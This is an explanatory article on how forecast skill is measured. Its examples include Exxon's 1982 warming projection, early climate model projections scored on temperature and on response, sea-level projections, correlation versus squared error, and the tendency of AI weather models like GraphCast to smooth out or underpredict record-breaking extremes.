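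Exxon's planners began with a high-growth forecast of the world's use of oil, gas and coal, and converted it into carbon emissions. They assumed that 53.5% of the carbon from fossil fuels would stay in the air, which gave a concentration of carbon dioxide for each future year. Finally, they assumed that a doubling of carbon dioxide would warm the world by 3.0°C. The figures in the briefing follow from

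warming since 1979 = 3.0 × log₂(C / 337)

where C is the concentration in parts per million and 337 is its value in 1979.

| Year | Carbon dioxide (parts per million) | Warming since 1979 (°C) |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 355 | 0.22 |
| 2000 | 374 | 0.45 |
| 2015 | 409 | 0.84 |
| 2030 | 450 | 1.25 |

Supran and colleagues gave this projection a skill score of 82% for 1982 to 2019 but found that it narrowly failed the uncertainty test. The gap was about 18% of the observed trend, so h must have been slightly less than 18% and the pass mark slightly more than 82%. The observed trend was about 0.18°C per decade, so the gap was about 0.032°C per decade.

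Ten of the 16 projections passed the uncertainty test, but only five scored higher than 82%. At least five therefore passed with lower scores than the projection that scored 82% and failed.

A projection can score high and still fail the uncertainty test largely because it has no uncertainty band. When Supran and colleagues counted each graph or table as one dataset, 10 of the 12 datasets passed. Only three datasets lacked uncertainty bars, and the two that failed, including the 1982 projection, were among them. Supran and colleagues point out that such projections have less "room for uncertainty" in the test. The interval for the 1982 projection could include the statistical uncertainty of the fitted trends, but not uncertainty about how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide.

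A very small band would have been enough for the projection to pass. If h were 0.030 and the gap 0.032, a band of ±0.013°C per decade, about 6% of the projected trend, would have raised h to nearly 0.033, which is larger than the gap.

The briefing's text gives a much wider range, 3.0 ± 1.5°C of warming for a doubling of carbon dioxide, but its table and graph show only the central case. The calculated warming is proportional to this figure, so the range amounts to ±50% of the trend. If this is treated as a 95% band, the pass mark falls from about 83% to about 40%, and the projection passes easily. Supran and colleagues applied their rule consistently, using only the error bars shown with a projection, but the failure is weak evidence against Exxon's scientists because they had stated the uncertainty in the same document.

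The briefing also had a lower estimate of the response. Climate Files' *1982 Memo to Exxon Management about CO2 Greenhouse Effect* notes that Glaser's summary put the warming from a doubling of CO2 at 1.3 to 3.1°C. The planners had reasoned that a response much above 3°C should already have produced detectable warming, and that the response was probably below 2°C if warming became detectable only in 2000. The table's 3.0°C is near the top of the range. The observed trend is well within the roughly 0.10 to 0.25°C per decade that the full range implies.

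A skill score of 82% fits a projected warming trend that was either 18% too high or 18% too low, and the paper's text does not specify which. The figures in the briefing suggest that it was too high, since they rise by about 0.24°C per decade between 1982 and 2019. The Earth has warmed by about 0.18°C per decade since 1981, according to NASA data in the Los Angeles Times' *Exxon Mobil publicly denied global warming for years but quietly predicted it* (2023). But these two trends give a skill score of only 67%, which is within the published interval of 61 to 92% but does not match the central score, so the direction of the error remains uncertain.

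Two datasets failed the test, one because it was too warm and the other because it was too cool. If the 1982 projection was the warm one, the 1977 projection, which was also too warm, must have passed. A projection with a skill of −22% would then have passed a test that one with 82% failed. This could happen only if the 1977 projection had a very wide uncertainty band, since its error was larger than the whole observed trend.

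### What "63 to 83%" counts

Supran and colleagues call "63 to 83%" of the projections accurate. These are the shares that passed the consistency test, ten of the 16 projections and ten of the 12 datasets. The second share is higher because a dataset with several emissions scenarios can pass as a whole even if some of its projections fail separately. Six projections failed, and so did two datasets. One of those datasets, from 1982, has only one projection, and no dataset has more than three, so the two contain at most four of the failed projections. At least two failed projections therefore belong to datasets that passed.

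The average skill and the share of projections that pass the uncertainty test can differ widely. If every projection missed by 10% of the observed trend and the uncertainties were only 5%, the average skill would be 90% but no projection would pass. With very wide uncertainty bands, all of them could pass even if the average skill were near zero.

### The four combinations

The table takes a skill above 0.7 as high. This cut-off is arbitrary, but it is close to the average in both studies.

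| | Consistent with observations | Not consistent with observations |
|---|---|---|
| **High skill** | Hansen 1981, scenario 1 (0.93) | Exxon 1982 (0.82) |
| **Low skill** | IPCC 1990 (0.63) | Rasool and Schneider 1971 (0.19) |

Scenario 1 of Hansen's 1981 paper has the strongest result, since its error was small and could have been due to chance. The 1982 Exxon projection was also close to the observed trend, but the data were precise enough to show that its error was more than chance. That may not matter to a user who needs only a rough idea of future warming, but a scientist would have reason to look for the cause, which could be the model, the assumed emissions or a missing uncertainty band.

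The IPCC's 1990 projection missed by about 37% of the observed trend, twice the relative error of the Exxon projection. It passed the uncertainty test, which shows only that the uncertainty was wide enough to cover the miss. If the gap persists, the projection could fail once there are more years of data. Rasool and Schneider's projection did poorly on both measures, but its skill was still positive, so it was slightly better than a forecast of no change.

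### Press accounts and ExxonMobil's reply

News coverage of the Exxon study often left out the reference forecast. The Harvard Gazette (2023) reported an average score of 72% for the company's own models and described a skill score as a measure of how well a forecast compares with what happens in real life. A reader could conclude that the projections were 72% correct, but the score only measures their errors relative to those of a forecast of no warming.

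Fortune (2023) took the top score of 99% to mean that the projection almost perfectly matched observed temperatures. This is nearly right, because the choice of reference hardly matters when the score is close to one. If the reference had been a continued trend instead of no change, and its error had been a third as large, a score of 99% would have fallen only to 97%, while a score of 72% would have fallen to 16%. But the 99% applies to the trend over 35 years, not to the temperature in each year.

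*New study in 'Science' puts a number on what Exxon knew*, a press release from the Potsdam Institute, where Rahmstorf works, was clearer about the other percentage. It described 63 to 83% as the share of projections consistent with later temperatures and reported the skill score separately.

The Los Angeles Times compared the average projected warming, 0.2°C per decade, with the observed 0.18°C instead of using skill scores. This is easier to understand, but it makes the projections look better than they were individually. Those two trends would give a skill score of 0.89, well above the projections' average score of 0.67, because projections that were too warm partly offset those that were too cool when averaged.

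In the statement that the Los Angeles Times quoted, ExxonMobil spokesperson Todd Spitler defended the company's conduct but did not dispute the projections or their scores. Spitler said that "those who suggest 'we knew' are wrong" and accused critics of presenting internal policy debates as a disinformation campaign. In the 2020 filing, before the study came out, Anderson had argued that Massachusetts quoted the documents selectively, and pointed to passages such as the briefing's statement that there was no unambiguous evidence of warming yet. That statement is compatible with a high skill score, because the score depends on temperatures measured after 1982.

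### More recent temperatures

Neither group appears to have published new scores with data for the 2020s. RealClimate's *2025 Updates* (2026) added the 2025 data to its own comparisons of models with observations and found the results broadly similar to the year before. But the observed trend is now higher than the figure of 0.18°C per decade. *Surface Air Temperature Trends, Climate Models vs Observations, 1979-2025* (Spencer, 2026) gives 0.205°C per decade in two of the main temperature records. The two figures come from different datasets and start in different years, so only part of the difference is due to recent warmth.

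A higher observed trend raises the skill score of projections that were too warm and lowers the score of those that were too cool. If the observed trend since 1981 were 10% higher and the projected trends stayed the same, the skill of Schneider and Thompson's projection, which was too warm, would rise from 0.76 to 0.87, and that of Hansen's scenario 2a, which was too cool, would fall from 0.77 to 0.70. If the 1982 Exxon projection was too warm, its score would rise from 0.82 to about 0.93.

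The pass marks would probably also rise, because the record is longer and the observed trend is larger. Projections that were too cool would then be less likely to pass. For those that were too warm, the result would depend on whether the gap shrank faster than h. In the example, the 1982 projection's gap would fall by more than half, so the projection would probably pass even without an uncertainty band.

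## Why a model can get the temperature right and the response wrong

To project global warming, a modeller has to estimate how fast the forcing will grow and how strongly the Earth will respond to it. The projected warming is roughly the product of the two, so a response that is too strong can cancel a forcing that is too weak. The projected temperature can then be right although both estimates are wrong, and a test that uses only temperature cannot detect the errors.

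### Separating the response from the forcing

To score the response separately, Hausfather and colleagues divide each model's warming by its forcing. They call the result implied TCR, after the transient climate response, which is the warming at the time when carbon dioxide has doubled after a gradual rise of about 70 years. The formula is

implied TCR = 3.7 × ΔT / ΔF

Here ΔT is the change in temperature, ΔF is the change in forcing from human activities in watts per square metre, and 3.7 is the forcing from a doubling of carbon dioxide. They plot temperature against forcing, fit a straight line and use its slope as ΔT/ΔF. They leave out volcanic and solar forcing because temperature does not respond immediately to sudden changes such as eruptions.

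If the Earth warms by 0.18°C per decade while the forcing grows by 0.39 watts per square metre per decade, the implied TCR is 3.7 × 0.18/0.39 = 1.7°C. A model that projects the same warming when the forcing grows by only 0.30 has an implied TCR of 2.2°C, so its response is too strong.

Let r be the model's response divided by the real one, and f its forcing growth divided by the real growth. The projected warming is then r × f times the real warming. With no change as the reference, the two skill scores are

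temperature skill = 1 − |r × f − 1|

response skill = 1 − |r − 1|

| Response (r) | Forcing (f) | Warming (r × f) | Temperature skill | Response skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 0.75 | 1.05 | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| 1.0 | 1.40 | 1.40 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.70 |

The model in the top row has the best temperature score, but with the correct forcing it would warm 40% too much. If the forcings it omits become less important, so that f rises from 0.75 to 0.95, its warming will be 1.33 times the real warming and its temperature skill will fall to 0.67. The model in the middle row has a perfect response and failed only because its forcing was wrong. In the bottom row, the errors in forcing and response have the same direction, so they compound.

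### Good on temperature, poor on response

A 1970 projection by J. Murray Mitchell is the clearest real example of errors that cancel. Hausfather and colleagues gave it a skill score of 0.91 for temperature but only 0.41 for response. Its implied transient climate response (TCR) was about 59% too high and inconsistent with observations.

The response was too strong because Mitchell's model assumed that the atmosphere adjusts instantly to a new forcing, whereas the ocean absorbs much of the heat and delays the warming. The economist Ross McKitrick's critique of the study (2020) lists the model's warming as 2.3°C for a doubling of carbon dioxide. That is moderate for the eventual warming, which the Charney report of 1979 estimated at 1.5 to 4.5°C, but high for the warming at the time of doubling.

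The model's forcing was too weak because it included only carbon dioxide. In a comment published with McKitrick's critique, Nic Lewis points out that total forcing has grown more than 50% faster than forcing from carbon dioxide since 1970. A model with the right carbon dioxide growth and no other forcing therefore has less than two-thirds of the real forcing growth, and can match the observed warming only if its response is more than 50% too strong. Of the 1970s projections, only Mitchell's had roughly the right growth in carbon dioxide, and the error in its response is close to what Lewis's argument implies.

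Other early models had the same two faults. Manabe's 1970 projection scored 0.84 on temperature and 0.51 on response, and Benson's scored 0.78 and 0.63. These modellers also overestimated the growth of carbon dioxide, which made up for some of the missing forcing. Sawyer's 1972 projection scored 0.83 on both. In *How good have climate models been at truly predicting the future?* (2019), Gavin Schmidt, one of the study's authors, calls Sawyer's projection the most accurate of the early models but describes its accuracy as "somewhat fortuitous".

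The 1982 Exxon projection has a similar pattern. Supran and colleagues gave it 82% on temperature but only 37% on response. The response score is low because the briefing's formula includes no ocean delay, so the projection's implied TCR is the 3.0°C that the planners assumed for a doubling of carbon dioxide. A score of 37% means that this was 1.63 times the observed value, which must have been about 1.8°C.

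The two scores together also help show that the projected warming was probably 18% too high rather than 18% too low. If it was too high, the projected forcing grew at 72% of the real rate (1.18/1.63), compared with 50% (0.82/1.63) if it was too low. The briefing's carbon dioxide was slightly too high, at 409 parts per million for 2015. Zaragoza Comendador (2020), in an analysis of the IPCC's early projections, gives measured values of 398.7 for 2014 and 408.5 for 2018. With carbon dioxide a little too high and the other gases missing, 72% is about what one would expect from Lewis's figure, while 50% is hard to explain.

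One later company projection, from 1997, has an even wider gap between its scores, with 93% for temperature and 34% for response. But it covers only 13 years, and the interval for its response score runs from −43% to 80%, so it is much weaker evidence of cancelling errors.

In Rasool and Schneider's 1971 projection, errors in response and forcing compounded. The projection scored 0.19 on temperature and 0.42 on response, so its response was about 42% of the real one and its forcing growth about 45%. Schmidt attributes the weak response mainly to the calculation leaving out how the stratosphere adjusts to extra carbon dioxide and how water vapour absorbs sunlight. Schneider and Thompson redid the calculation in 1981, and their version scored 0.76 on temperature and 0.82 on response.

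### Poor on temperature, good on response

In their 1988 paper, Hansen and colleagues expected the emissions in Scenario A to end up "on the high side of reality", considered Scenario B perhaps the most plausible, and assumed drastic cuts in Scenario C. Scenario B overestimated the warming by 54%, but its forcing also grew 27% too fast, mainly because of methane and halocarbons (a group of industrial gases that includes the CFCs). Dividing one by the other gives

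1.54 / 1.27 = 1.21

The response was therefore about 21% too strong, which gives a skill of 0.79, the same as the published score. The table shows the same calculation for two other projections that were too warm, using warming ratios derived from their temperature scores.

| Projection | Temperature skill | Warming ÷ real | Forcing growth ÷ real | Response ÷ real | Response skill, calculated | Response skill, published |
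|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hansen 1988, Scenario A | 0.38 | 1.62 | 1.97 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Hansen 1988, Scenario B | 0.48 | 1.54 | 1.27 | 1.21 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| IPCC 1990 | 0.63 | 1.37 | 1.55 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.86 |

All three had an implied transient climate response (TCR) consistent with observations. The IPCC's 1990 projection was too warm even though its response appears slightly too weak, so a reader who saw only the temperatures would have wrongly concluded that the model responded too strongly.

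Supran and colleagues found an even sharper contrast in the 1985 paper by Hoffert and Flannery, whose three scenarios all came from the same model:

| Emissions scenario | Temperature skill | Response skill |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 64% | 77% |
| Middle | 99% | 89% |
| High | 28% | 92% |

Of the 16 projections that Exxon or ExxonMobil scientists reported, the high scenario has the best response score and the second-worst temperature score. The temperature scores differ by up to 71 points because the scenarios assumed different emissions. The response scores differ by only 15 points, which is what we would expect if they mainly measure the model.

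Adjusting for forcing does not generally raise scores. Of the 17 projections in the other study, eight had a response score higher than their temperature score, eight had a lower one, and one had equal scores. The average was 0.69 on both measures. Supran and colleagues also found equal averages, at 67%, although the average for the company's own models rose from 72% to 75% after the adjustment.

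Ten of the 17 projections passed the consistency test on temperature, and 14 passed on response. Five that had failed on temperature passed on response, while Mitchell's passed on temperature and failed on response. All five had better scores on response, but the test was also easier to pass because uncertainty about the real forcing widens the interval. That uncertainty comes largely from the cooling effect of aerosols (small airborne particles). Manabe's 1970 projection passed on response with a skill score of only 0.51, and the interval around that score runs from −0.11 to 0.94.

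Whether the company's projections did better on response or on temperature depends on whether one counts projections or datasets. Of the 16 projections, 12 passed on response and ten on temperature, but of the 12 datasets, only nine passed on response and ten on temperature. All three datasets that failed on response had too strong a response.

### Does adjusting for forcing excuse a failed forecast?

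A forecaster who predicts too much warming can blame the inputs. In a comment on Schmidt's article, Roger Pielke Jr. reposted an argument from 2008 that Hansen's forecast, like the IPCC's in 1990, had "overshot the mark". Pielke agreed that nobody can predict energy use or policy and that Hansen was right to offer a range of scenarios. But he argued that scenarios A and B were both fair comparisons with the real world by 2007, and that observed temperatures lay below all three scenarios. Ten years later, however, the observed warming trend was between those of B and C.

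Schmidt replies to this kind of criticism by separating climate physics from human behaviour. Even a model with perfect physics will project the wrong temperature if its users assume the wrong emissions. A reader of the article compared this to a doctor who estimates a patient's cancer risk at one and at two packs of cigarettes a day. If the patient actually smokes a pack and a half, that doesn't make either estimate wrong.

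This protects well against errors in emissions, but to get from emissions to forcing, a modeller first has to work out how much of the emitted gas stays in the air, which is a question of physics, chemistry and biology. Zaragoza Comendador argues that the IPCC's 1990 projection went wrong largely at this step. In its business-as-usual scenario, carbon dioxide rose by 67.9 parts per million from 1990 to 2018, about 25% more than the measured rise of 54.1. Yet real emissions from fossil fuels were higher than in the scenario, and total emissions probably were too.

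The scenario overestimated the share of emissions that would stay in the air. It assumed emissions of 237.6 billion tonnes of carbon from 1991 to 2018, enough to raise the CO2 concentration by 111.6 parts per million if all of it stayed in the air. The scenario projected 60.8% of that rise. The same IPCC report had estimated the share at 48 ± 8% for the 1980s. Zaragoza Comendador calculates that the actual share was 55% when only fossil fuel emissions are counted, and adding his figures for cement and land use lowers it to about 47%.

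The error for methane was larger. The scenario had methane rising from about 1,700 to 2,500 parts per billion by 2018, but the real level reached about 1,850, so the projected increase was five or six times the real one. Zaragoza Comendador attributes this error to physical science as well. That conclusion is less secure than the one about carbon dioxide, because methane from farms and landfills is hard to measure and slower growth in emissions could explain part of the difference. Zaragoza Comendador accepts that human action caused the error for CFCs and similar gases, which were restricted by a treaty, the Montreal Protocol.

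Schmidt's defence is therefore incomplete for the 1990 projection. The projection calculates concentrations from emissions, forcing from concentrations, and warming from forcing. The response score tests only the last step. Adjusting for forcing removes mistakes about human behaviour, but it also removes scientific mistakes about how much carbon dioxide the oceans and forests absorb. To test the first step, a verifier would have to run the old carbon-cycle model with the real emissions and compare the resulting concentrations with measurements.

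The temperature score is the one to use for judging a forecast as issued. Somebody who planned a sea wall in 1990 needed the projected temperature to be right, whatever the source of any error. The response score is more useful for deciding whether to trust the same model with a new emissions scenario. The IPCC's 2021 report includes a chart, *Assessing past projections of global temperature change*, that plots old projections against both time and forcing, so readers can make either comparison.

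### Where implied TCR misleads

Dividing warming by forcing works only if warming is roughly proportional to forcing. This isn't true in Scenario C, where forcing stayed roughly constant after 2000 but the model continued to warm because its ocean was still responding to the earlier increase in forcing.

Suppose that forcing rises by 1 watt per square metre and then stays constant, and that the model has warmed by 0.40°C by the end of the rise. The implied TCR is 3.7 × 0.40 = 1.5°C. If the model warms by another 0.15°C over the next 17 years, the same calculation gives 3.7 × 0.55 = 2.0°C. The implied TCR has risen by more than a third without any change in the model.

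Scenario C scored 0.66 on temperature, because it warmed about a third too little, but only 0.28 on response. Taken literally, the response score means its response was 72% too strong. Scenario B came from the same model and its response was only 21% too strong, so most of the apparent error in C must come from the method. Hausfather and colleagues use Scenario C to illustrate the method's limits.

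Scenario A has the opposite problem. When forcing grows very fast, the ocean lags further behind and the implied TCR is too low. This probably explains why the response looks 18% too weak in A and 21% too strong in B, although their scores are almost identical. McKitrick used a different regression and found the same order, with implied TCRs of 1.5°C for A, 1.9°C for B and 2.4°C for C. For most of the other projections, the forcing grew no more than 1.3 times as fast as the real forcing, so the problem should be much smaller.

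McKitrick's main objection is statistical. Temperature varies around a steady trend, while forcing behaves more like a series that drifts without returning to a fixed line, so a regression of one on the other can look far more precise than it is. When McKitrick instead compared yearly changes in temperature with yearly changes in forcing, the 95% intervals for the observed transient climate response (TCR) included zero, negative values and implausibly high ones.

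This is a reason to distrust narrow intervals around implied TCR, but not evidence that the models' responses were wrong. Most of the information about the response is in the gradual rise of temperature and forcing over decades, while natural variability dominates yearly changes. McKitrick concedes that the alternative method discards a lot of information.

Natural variability can also distort the observed response. The eruption of Mount Pinatubo cooled the Earth in the early 1990s, near the start of the period used to judge Hansen's forecast, which made the later warming look faster. When McKitrick removed the estimated effects of volcanoes and El Niño, the observed trend for 1988–2017 fell from 0.20 to 0.15°C per decade in one temperature record. Scenario B's trend was 0.28°C per decade, but its forcing was 27% too high. Dividing the trend by 1.27 to correct for this gives 0.22°C per decade,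 which is 1.10 times the original observed trend and 1.47 times the adjusted one. Scenario B's response skill therefore falls from 0.90 to 0.53 when the adjusted trend is used.

The adjustment may be too large. McKitrick's regression had no term for greenhouse warming, so it could have attributed some of that warming to the recovery from Pinatubo. The two observed trends also did not differ significantly in McKitrick's test. Still, the example shows that a response score can depend heavily on how a verifier treats a single eruption.

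Differences in how forcing is defined also complicate the comparison. The IPCC assumed in 1990 that doubling carbon dioxide adds 4 watts per square metre, while the implied TCR calculation uses 3.7. Zaragoza Comendador suggests measuring forcing in equivalent doublings instead. On that basis, the excess forcing in the 1990 projection falls from 55% to about 43%, and its response rises from 0.88 to about 0.95 times the observed response. The 1990 projection also left out ozone in the lower atmosphere, which added about 0.07 watts per square metre between 1990 and 2016.

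Even a good response score does not prove that a scientist's reasoning was sound. Wallace Broecker's 1975 projection scored 0.85 on temperature and 0.72 on response, and was consistent with observations on both. Broecker predicted that a natural cooling would soon give way to a natural warming, which carbon dioxide would amplify. The warming began about a year later, but Broecker concluded in *When climate change predictions are right for the wrong reasons* (2017) that his original analysis had been flawed.

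### Offsetting errors in sea-level projections

Sea-level rise is the sum of several parts, including the expansion of warming water, melting glaciers and ice loss from Greenland and Antarctica. When a model overestimates some parts and underestimates others, the errors cancel.

In 1996 the IPCC projected that the sea would rise by almost 8 cm over the next 30 years. Satellites have since measured a rise of about 9 cm, according to Tulane University's *Study finds sea-level projections from the 1990s were spot on*, which describes a 2025 evaluation by Torbjörn Törnqvist and colleagues. The projection therefore has a skill score of nearly 0.9 against a forecast of no change. But it underestimated the contribution of the ice sheets by more than 2 cm. Since the total was only about 1 cm too low, the projection must have overestimated the other contributions by a combined 1 cm or so, though this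 figure is rough because it comes from subtracting rounded numbers.

The errors only partly cancelled. If every contribution except the ice sheets had been exactly right, the projection would have been about 7 cm and its skill slightly below 0.8. If the IPCC had instead corrected only the ice sheets, the largest known error, the projection would have been about 10 cm and its skill almost unchanged, at about 0.9.

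The IPCC's 1990 projection was much less accurate. Its business-as-usual scenario had the sea rising by 20 cm between 1990 and 2030, while Zaragoza Comendador estimated in 2020 that the real figure would be about 13 cm. The IPCC also wrote in 1990 that it could not judge from the data whether the Antarctic ice sheet was gaining or losing ice overall. In the mid-1990s, scientists still knew little about how warm ocean water can destabilise the ice sheet from below, and ice from Greenland has since flowed into the sea faster than they expected.

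The ice-sheet error matters more for the future than for the past 30 years. The rate of sea-level rise has doubled over that period, and projections for the rest of the century include an unlikely but possible collapse of part of the ice sheets. An excess of 1 cm elsewhere in the calculation could not offset the error from missing such a collapse.

Newer projections for individual regions can also match total sea-level rise better than its parts. Camargo, in *A comparison between regional sea-level projections and observations*, reports that projections and observations agree within the 90% confidence interval over 96% of the ocean's area, after filtering out most of the natural variability. But the projections tended to overestimate the rise from added water, such as meltwater, which is the opposite of the IPCC's error in 1996.

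## How correlation, error and probability measures can disagree

A temperature forecast can rise and fall on the right days but be 5°C too warm throughout, or have the right average but vary far too little. Each measure of forecast quality is sensitive to only some of these faults, so the same forecast can score well on one measure and badly on another.

### What correlation leaves out

Correlation, r, measures how closely forecasts and observations rise and fall together. Adding a constant to every forecast or multiplying every forecast by a positive constant does not change it. The ten temperature forecasts used earlier have a correlation of 0.91 with the observations. If the forecaster had written the forecasts in Fahrenheit and the verifier had read them as Celsius, the correlation would still be 0.91, but the skill on MSE would fall from 0.80 to about −39.

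Correlation is almost useless for comparing warming trends, because any two rising straight lines have a correlation of exactly 1. Exxon's 1977 trend was about 2.2 times the observed one and had a skill score of −22%, while the 1982 projection scored 82%, yet both trend lines correlate perfectly with the observed line.

Murphy (1988), in *Skill Scores Based on the Mean Square Error*, worked out how correlation and skill are related. If the error measure is MSE and the reference forecast is the average of the observations, then

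SS = r² − (r − s_f/s_o)² − (b/s_o)²

Here s_f and s_o are the standard deviations of the forecasts and the observations, and b is the bias, which is the average forecast minus the average observation. The formula follows from writing out the MSE:

MSE = b² + s_f² + s_o² − 2 × r × s_f × s_o

The reference has an MSE of s_o², so dividing the forecast's MSE by s_o² and subtracting the result from one gives the skill score. Rearranging the terms gives Murphy's version.

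The term r² measures potential skill, which is the score the forecasts would get if the other two terms were zero. The middle term penalizes forecasts that vary too much or too little. It is zero when s_f/s_o equals r rather than 1, so the best-scoring forecasts vary less than the weather does. The last term penalizes forecasts that are too high or too low on average.

For the ten temperature forecasts, the formula gives 0.836 − 0.020 − 0.013 = 0.80. Nearly all of their lost skill comes from imperfect correlation. The penalties can be much larger:

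| Forecast | r | s_f/s_o | b/s_o | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good timing, large bias | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| Good timing, no bias | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.90 |
| Weaker timing, no bias | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.49 |
| Weaker timing, swings too large | 0.70 | 1.40 | 0 | 0 |

The forecast in the top row has a very high correlation, but its skill is only 0.9025 − 0 − 0.81 = 0.09. The forecast in the third row has a much lower correlation but more than five times the skill.

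Which of these two forecasts is better depends on whether anybody can correct the bias. If the first forecast is always too warm by the same amount, subtracting that amount raises its skill from 0.09 to 0.90. No adjustment of this kind can raise the third forecast's skill above 0.49. *Forecast verification using Information and Noise* (Bonavita and Geer, 2025), a memorandum for the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, notes that such corrections are as good as the diagnosis of the fault, provided that the fault's statistics stay the same.

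Weather centres have long reported the anomaly correlation, which is the correlation between forecast and observed departures from climatology. Murphy and Epstein (1989) applied the same decomposition to it in *Skill scores and correlation coefficients in model verification*. According to Bonavita and Geer, Murphy and Epstein concluded that the anomaly correlation is incomplete without the bias and how much the forecast varies.

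### Why squared error rewards smooth forecasts

Suppose 10 mm of rain falls in one of ten cells on a map and the other nine stay dry. The table compares four forecasts.

| Forecast | MSE (mm²) | Mean absolute error (mm) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 mm in the right cell | 0 | 0 |
| 10 mm in a wrong cell | 20 | 2.0 |
| No rain anywhere | 10 | 1.0 |
| 1 mm in every cell | 9 | 1.8 |

A forecast that puts the storm in the wrong cell is penalized twice, once for the missed rain and once for the false alarm. Its squared errors add up to 10² + 10² = 200, so the MSE over the ten cells is 20. Forecasting no rain leaves a single error of 10 mm and an MSE of 10. Forecasting 1 mm everywhere gives one error of 9 mm and nine of 1 mm, so the MSE is (81 + 9)/10 = 9.

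Of the three wrong forecasts, the uniform drizzle therefore has the lowest MSE, even though no cell received drizzle. The misplaced storm has the highest because it is wrong in two cells, an effect meteorologists call the double penalty. It also has the highest mean absolute error, but on that measure the dry forecast scores better than the drizzle. The rankings differ because the mean of the possible outcomes minimises the expected squared error, while the median minimises the expected absolute error. Each cell has a one in ten chance of 10 mm, so the mean is 1 mm and the median is zero.

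Many users would prefer the forecast with the misplaced storm. JWGFVR describes a detailed model that correctly predicts isolated thunderstorms in a region but puts them in the wrong spots. Most standard measures would rate this forecast as poor, although it could be very valuable to a human forecaster writing the public forecast.

Smoothing is a correct response to uncertainty if the aim is a low MSE. Suppose a forecaster is 50% sure which cell will get the rain and considers the other nine equally likely. Forecasting 5 mm in the favoured cell and about 0.6 mm in each of the others gives the lowest expected MSE, about 7.2, compared with 10 for forecasting the full storm in the favoured cell. But if flood warnings start at 8 mm, this forecaster will trigger one only when at least 80% sure of the location.

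### Separating information from noise

Bonavita and Geer's memorandum offers a way to detect this kind of smoothing. It adapts a method that Feng, Toth, Zhang and Peña published in 2024. The forecast's departure from climatology has a part that matches the observed pattern and a part that is unrelated to it. If the matching part is too small or too large, the shortfall or excess is the information error. The unrelated part is the noise error. Together they make up the whole error:

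RMSE² = (information error)² + (noise error)²

If the forecast has no bias and k stands for s_f/s_o, the two parts are

information error = s_o × |1 − k × r|

noise error = s_o × k × √(1 − r²)

The next table applies these formulas to a forecast with a correlation of 0.6. All the errors are in multiples of s_o.

| Size of swings (k) | Information error | Noise error | RMSE | Skill on MSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
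| 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.20 |
| 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.48 | 0.80 | 0.36 |
| 1.67 | 0 | 1.33 | 1.33 | −0.78 |

Shrinking the forecast's swings to 60% of a realistic size raises the skill from 0.20 to 0.36. The improvement comes entirely from lower noise, but the information error rises by more than half.

Bonavita and Geer tried this on changes to the European centre's model. One change to its time-stepping significantly reduced RMSE in the stratosphere, but it also made the forecasts less variable, and in places the information error got worse. Another change reduced the artificial mixing of air above the weather layer. Its effect on RMSE outside the tropics was mixed, but the increases came only from noise, because the forecasts had become more variable and more realistic. A developer who looked only at RMSE could have accepted the first change without question and rejected the second.

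Bonavita and Geer also compared the average of the centre's ensemble with its unperturbed run, which starts from the best estimate of the current weather. An ensemble is a set of forecasts of the same thing, whose spread expresses the uncertainty. For ten-day forecasts of pressure patterns about 5.5 km above the Northern Hemisphere, the ensemble average had a lower error and a higher correlation, above 0.7 compared with around 0.6. But the part of the forecast that matched the observed pattern was larger in the unperturbed run, at 626 units compared with 549. They conclude that the unperturbed run has the higher fundamental skill.

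That conclusion seems too strong. Multiplying every departure in the ensemble average by 1.14 would raise its information to the same 626 units and, given the two correlations, still leave it with about a quarter less noise than the unperturbed run. But the multiplication adds nothing to what a user can learn about the weather from the forecasts. The bottom row of the table shows the same weakness, since exaggerating the swings removes the information error completely while making the forecast worse than climatology. The split is a good way to find out whether a lower RMSE came from smoothing, but low information error alone does not make a forecast good. Bonavita and Geer recommend using the split alongside other measures.

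They then applied the split to GraphCast, an AI weather model from Google DeepMind that was trained on past weather to minimise squared error. From March 2024 to February 2025, its RMSE for the same pressure patterns was lower than that of the European centre's physics-based forecasts. Its information error was also lower, and the lead was equivalent to about 12 hours of extra forecast range. For temperature near the ground, GraphCast again had the lower RMSE, but the physics-based forecasts had a similar or lower information error. Much of GraphCast's advantage near the surface therefore came from smoother forecasts.

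### AI weather models and record-breaking weather

Smoothing matters most for extremes, which are rare enough to have little effect on an average score. In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) tested three AI models (GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi) on weather beyond anything in their main training period. For every land location outside Antarctica and every calendar month, they took the highest and lowest temperatures and the strongest wind in the ERA5 data from 1979 to 2017. They then found every case in 2020 that broke these records, which gave 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. They compared the AI models with HRES, the European centre's single high-resolution physics-based forecast.

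Over all the weather of 2020, GraphCast and Fuxi had a lower RMSE than HRES for temperature at most lead times, and all three AI models did better than HRES for wind. But for record-breaking heat, cold and wind, HRES had the lowest error at almost every lead time. The AI models forecast too few records and made them too mild. Their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the old record, as if there were a soft limit on how extreme their forecasts could be. The results for 2018 were similar.

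Zhang and colleagues interpret this as a failure to extrapolate. The AI models learned from past weather and contain no physical laws, so they have little basis for predicting weather outside the range of their training data.

Judging forecasts only on days when a record fell creates a statistical problem. Suppose that, given everything a forecaster knows, tomorrow's temperature is normally distributed around 30°C with a standard deviation of 2°C, and the record is 33°C. The best possible forecast is 30°C. Another forecaster always adds 3°C, and so forecasts 33°C.

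| Forecast | RMSE on all such days (°C) | RMSE on record days only (°C) |
|---|---|---|
| 30°C | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| 33°C | 3.6 | 1.2 |

The exaggerated forecast is worse overall but looks far better on record days, a problem statisticians call the forecaster's dilemma. Zhang and colleagues were aware of it and ran a second comparison on cases in which both HRES and a version of GraphCast had forecast a record. HRES still did better, though this comparison had far fewer cases.

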